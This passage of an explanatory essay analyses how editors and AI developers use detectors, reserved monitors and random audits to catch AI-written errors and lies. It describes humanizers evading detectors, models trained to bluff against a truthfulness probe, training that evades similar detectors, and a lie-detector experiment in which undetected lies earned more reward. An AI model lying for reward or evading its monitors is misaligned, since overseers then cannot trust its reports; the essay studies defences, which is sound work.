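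A false flag also does less harm here than when it leads to an accusation of cheating. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the editor would have 208 flagged texts but time to check only 200, and would find about 39 errors instead of 40. The eight human writers would get an extra fact-check, which could improve their work.

The table assumes that evaders make no more errors than other AI users. That may be too optimistic, because people who don't check their facts may also be the most eager to hide their use of AI, and humanizers can add errors. Suppose 80% of the AI texts evade the detector and contain 38 of the 40 errors in AI texts. The 40 flagged texts then contain only 2 errors. Checking them and 160 others finds 15 errors, slightly fewer than checking 200 texts at random. The advantage of checking flagged texts first also disappears if AI text is at least as accurate as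 human text.

A quick screen for errors, like ACL's search for suspicious references, might be a better way to choose which texts to check. Suppose a screen flags half of the 80 faulty texts and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 132 texts, 40 of them faulty, and the 68 remaining checks of unflagged texts would find about three more. Writers can try to evade this screen too, but one way to pass it is to correct the references.

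### Keeping a monitor out of training

Developers can train a model on one monitor's verdicts and reserve another for testing the finished model. Training can't directly reward a model for exploiting flaws in a monitor it never uses. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe, for example, still ranked true and false answers well in models that had learned to bluff, although it needed a new threshold.

The monitor held in reserve has to use different clues from the monitor used in training. Training a model against Fast-DetectGPT also helped its text evade Binoculars, a similar detector, so Binoculars would have been nearly useless as a reserve. Rivera Soto and colleagues' style detector would still have identified the text as AI-written.

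If a developer keeps a monitor out of training, the model doesn't learn from the errors that only that monitor catches. A developer with one excellent fact-checker and one poor one may not want to reserve the excellent one and train on the poor one. A reserved monitor also becomes less reliable if the developer responds to a failed final test by changing the training until a model passes, because the test is then part of the optimization. The developer needs to find out why the model failed, which takes longer than training until the monitor stops flagging it.

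Secrecy is most useful for monitors that are easier to fool than to satisfy honestly. Someone with unlimited access to an AI-text detector can reword a document until it passes. But if a conference lets authors run its reference checker before they submit, many will use it to find and correct mistakes, so keeping that checker secret would mainly prevent those corrections.

### Random audits

The editor in the earlier example could use all 200 checks on flagged texts but would then learn nothing about the unflagged ones. If the editor instead checks 160 flagged texts and a random 40 of the others, and there is no evasion, the checks find an average of 34 errors per batch instead of 40.

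In return, the editor can notice when the detector stops working, though not quickly if the audits are small. If 80% of AI texts start to evade the detector, the error rate among unflagged texts rises from 5% to 7.5%. In an audit of 40 texts, the editor would then find three errors on average instead of two, too small a difference to notice. Over ten batches, the editor would find about 30 errors instead of 20. If the rate were still 5%, 30 or more errors would turn up only about 2% of the time.

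Random audits can also discourage deception in training, where the audits by Moya and colleagues reversed a decline in correctness. In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, an undetected lie earned 2 and the truth earned 1. Suppose an exact auditor checks a random share q of answers, and a lie that the auditor catches costs L. A lie then earns, on average,

2(1 − q) − Lq,

and the truth pays better when q is greater than 1/(2 + L). If L is 1, as in the experiment, the auditor has to check more than a third of the answers. If L is 18, just over 5% is enough. Unlike the probe, a random audit by an exact checker also catches every kind of lie equally often.

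This works only if the audit is exact, and large penalties make the auditor's mistakes more damaging. Rare audits also make the training signal inconsistent. If training compares eight answers at a time and the auditor checks 5% of them, about two-thirds of the groups contain no audited answer. In those groups, lies still get more reward than the truth. Honesty gets more reward only on average, so the model may need many training steps to learn it.

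Courts face the same tradeoff between the chance of catching an offense and the size of the penalty. A judge who can't check every citation may need to impose larger fines on the lawyers who get caught. The Sixth Circuit checked every citation in the briefs to set its own fines, and called this work more than a burden.

### False confidence in unlabeled content

Labels can also make people less careful. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion article in *Time*, Ziv (2026) argues that these tools may create false confidence in content "marked as genuine". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* raises a similar objection to a proposal to put a bright red border around every AI-generated image. Because much of the technology is open source, many fakes would have no border, and people might trust them more as a result.

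Among the editor's 1,000 texts, an unflagged text has a 5% chance of containing an error if the detector is perfect, compared with 8% for a text picked at random. Once 80% of AI texts evade the detector, that chance rises to 7.5%. A reader who still treats the lack of a flag as reassurance is then less cautious, even though the risk is almost the same as for a random text.

One reply is that people should draw no conclusion from a missing mark. The digital-rights group EFF explains that most images online will have neither a watermark showing that AI made them nor a signed record showing that a camera did. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* welcomes the EU's rules but argues that people also need a shared understanding of what the marks mean. Both replies depend on people learning to ignore something that looks informative, which many may not do.

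Institutions can protect themselves more easily, because an editor can keep checking some unflagged texts whatever readers believe. Labels for errors could cause the same misunderstanding as labels for AI. If a website puts warnings on articles that failed a fact-check, readers may assume that the others passed, even if nobody checked them. The website could avoid this by labeling the unchecked articles too.
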